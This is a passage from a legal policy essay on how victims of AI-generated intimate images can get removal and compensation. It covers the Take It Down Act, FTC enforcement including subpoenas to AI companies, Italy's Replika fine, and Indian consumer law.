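EFF made these arguments before the removal duty began, and based them on the law's incentives rather than a count of wrongful removals. The law also gives platforms more freedom to refuse requests than EFF suggests. The FTC can penalise only a failure to comply "reasonably", and the legal protection covers removals where the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent. A site could refuse a request about an obvious cartoon of a clothed politician with little risk, though a nervous site may still find it easier to delete the cartoon.

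Congress could reduce this danger while keeping the 48-hour limit by adopting rules similar to those in American copyright law, which lets the person who posted the material object to its removal and makes anyone who knowingly sends a false notice liable for damages. A victim might hesitate to report material if an honest mistake could make her liable, so the penalty should cover only deliberate lies. Greeno (2025), in *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, also proposes amending the Act, but calls it a "monumental step" despite its ambiguous wording.

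### From discovery to payment

Suppose a nurse in Ohio hears from a colleague that a realistic nude picture of her is on a discussion site. A stranger took her face from the hospital's staff page and used an AI tool to generate the rest. She has never used the tool.

A woman whose intimate image has been posted online should save the image, its web address and the date before she asks for removal, because the site may delete her evidence along with the post. She then sends the site a signed request that identifies the image and gives her contact details. The site has 48 hours to respond by removing it. A cropped copy is not identical to the original, so she may need to report it separately, and she has to contact every other site herself. StopNCII, a free service that the FTC recommends in advice reprinted in Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026),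 can help by making a digital fingerprint of the image on her own device and sharing only the fingerprint with participating platforms. A foreign site with no business in the United States may ignore both the request and the fingerprint.

If the picture is still there on Wednesday, she can report the site to the FTC, as the agency explains in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Her report may help the agency build a case, but the FTC does not usually act for individuals, and the Act gives her no right to sue the site for ignoring her. She can also go to the police, who are more likely to help if they can tell who posted the picture.

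Finding that person is often the hardest step. The account may have a false name, so her lawyer would have to sue an unknown defendant and ask the court to order the site to hand over the account's internet address. A second order, to the internet provider, might identify a household. Each order can take weeks, and providers keep these records for only a limited time. Courts may also require her to show that her claim is sound before they unmask anyone, since the same procedure could expose an anonymous critic. If the person hid their internet address or lives abroad, she may be unable to find them.

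Victims in this position are easy to exploit. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to people being blackmailed with intimate images. The agency alleges that the firm misled them into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. The firm charged them thousands of dollars, according to *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026), and a court has temporarily halted its activities.

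Suppose the nurse does find the man who posted the picture. A 2022 federal law lets victims claim $150,000 and legal fees from someone who discloses an intimate image of them, without proving how much they lost. Congress wrote it with real images in mind, so he could argue that it does not cover generated ones, and she might have to rely on state law. She can ask the court to let her sue under a pseudonym, because a lawsuit in her own name could draw more people's attention to the picture.

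The person who caused the harm may have no money. If the victim spends $20,000 to find and sue him and he can pay only $5,000, she wins the case but loses $15,000. Insurance seldom covers deliberate harm of this kind, so a lawyer who works for a share of the award would rather sue a company.

The discussion site has strong protection because American law generally does not hold platforms liable for what their users post. The developer of the AI tool has less, since its system made the picture, and the women suing over Grok's images are testing whether such a developer must pay. But the nurse first has to find out which tool he used. The picture may not show it, so she may need his phone or account records. She should ask the developer early to preserve those records, though she probably won't see them until a judge allows the case to proceed. In the EU, an injured patient bringing a product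 claim can get help from court-ordered disclosure and legal presumptions, but the nurse has no European claim and may not have a medically recognised injury.

Many companies' terms require users to take disputes to private arbitration and forbid them to join a class action. The nurse never accepted the developer's terms, so they should not bind her. Her position would be weaker if she used another of the company's services through an account, as hundreds of millions of people now do with the largest chatbots. The company could then argue that the arbitration clause covers every dispute between them. Another 2022 federal law lets people refuse arbitration in sexual harassment disputes, but a court would have to decide whether a fake image counts as sexual harassment.

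A criminal conviction could get a victim paid without a lawsuit. The Take It Down Act requires the court to order a convicted publisher to compensate the victim for her losses, which could include therapy and missed work. The prosecutor pays for the investigation, and the court must issue the order even if the publisher can't pay at the time. But a prosecutor has to take the case first, and a publisher in prison earns little to pay her with.

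### What public enforcement adds

A public agency can demand evidence that the nurse could never afford to pursue. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation it began that summer. The demands, first revealed in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also told Anthropic executives to testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). It did this without first filing a lawsuit or finding an injured person to bring one.

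The FTC is using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which suits a case where a company advertised more safety than its tests supported. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach under this power. It obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it. The Take It Down Act is stronger because it makes even a first failure to remove images punishable. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, so the investigation may affect the company's behaviour before any ruling.

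Agencies also choose their targets. Curi writes that the government's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. The evidence for this is thin, since OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena and people at other AI companies have also received demands to testify. Still, a victim cannot control whether an agency takes up her problem or drops it.

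A regulator can order a company to stop using people's data and can fine it, but the process can take years, as a completed case from Italy shows. The American company Luka runs Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children. In April 2025, it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data and had not explained that use properly. It also found that Luka had no working age check at the time of the first order, although Luka said minors could not use the service.

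The emergency order came quickly, but the final decision took another 26 months. The fine went to the state. A user who wanted compensation would have had to sue Luka separately and show actual damage, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a GDPR breach alone is not enough. The authority's findings would make that claim easier, since the user would not have to investigate the company from the beginning.

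### Consumer law in India

India's consumer commissions are a cheaper forum than most countries offer, because complainants don't need a lawyer and small claims carry no filing fee. Yet in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no AI-related consumer case in the courts. They suggest that consumers may not know their rights and that the institutions may lack technical skill.

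The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 makes manufacturers, sellers and service providers liable for defective products and poor services. Kumar and colleagues think these categories are wide enough to cover everyone in the AI value chain:

| Company | Likely category under Indian law |
|---|---|
| Supplier of training data | Manufacturer |
| Developer of the model | Manufacturer |
| Firm that fine-tunes the model | Seller, and also service provider if it runs the service |
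| Business that only uses the tuned model | Service provider |

The Act contains no rule for dividing liability among the developer, the deployer and the user. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose AI tool classifies a patient's cancer as harmless. The hospital, the maker of the scanner, the developer of the algorithm and the supplier of unrepresentative images may all have contributed to the error. The Act sets separate grounds for liability for developers, deployers and users, which assumes that their contributions can be told apart. This is seldom possible when the fault lies in a trained model. By contrast, courts divide fault by relative share under Colorado's law, and victims can collect full compensation from one liable company under the EU's directive. Kumar and colleagues suggest looking at an American doctrine that makes every business in the chain of distribution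 liable to the consumer. The patient would then not have to work out each company's share, though the companies would still have to do so among themselves.

The Act's other limits may exclude more people than the missing rule does. It does not cover free services, so many chatbot users have no claim for poor service, and the daughter in the pharmacy case might not have one either. Its definition of harm in product claims excludes economic loss, and includes distress only when it accompanies injury, illness or property damage. Both limits would weaken the nurse's case, since she bought nothing and the main harm she suffered is humiliation.

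She might do better in India with a claim over her "personality rights", which protect a person's name, face and voice. Kumar and colleagues observe that people often bring these claims in Indian courts, in sharp contrast to the consumer cases. But many of the best-known claimants are film stars, who can afford to go to a High Court and whose faces have an obvious commercial value.
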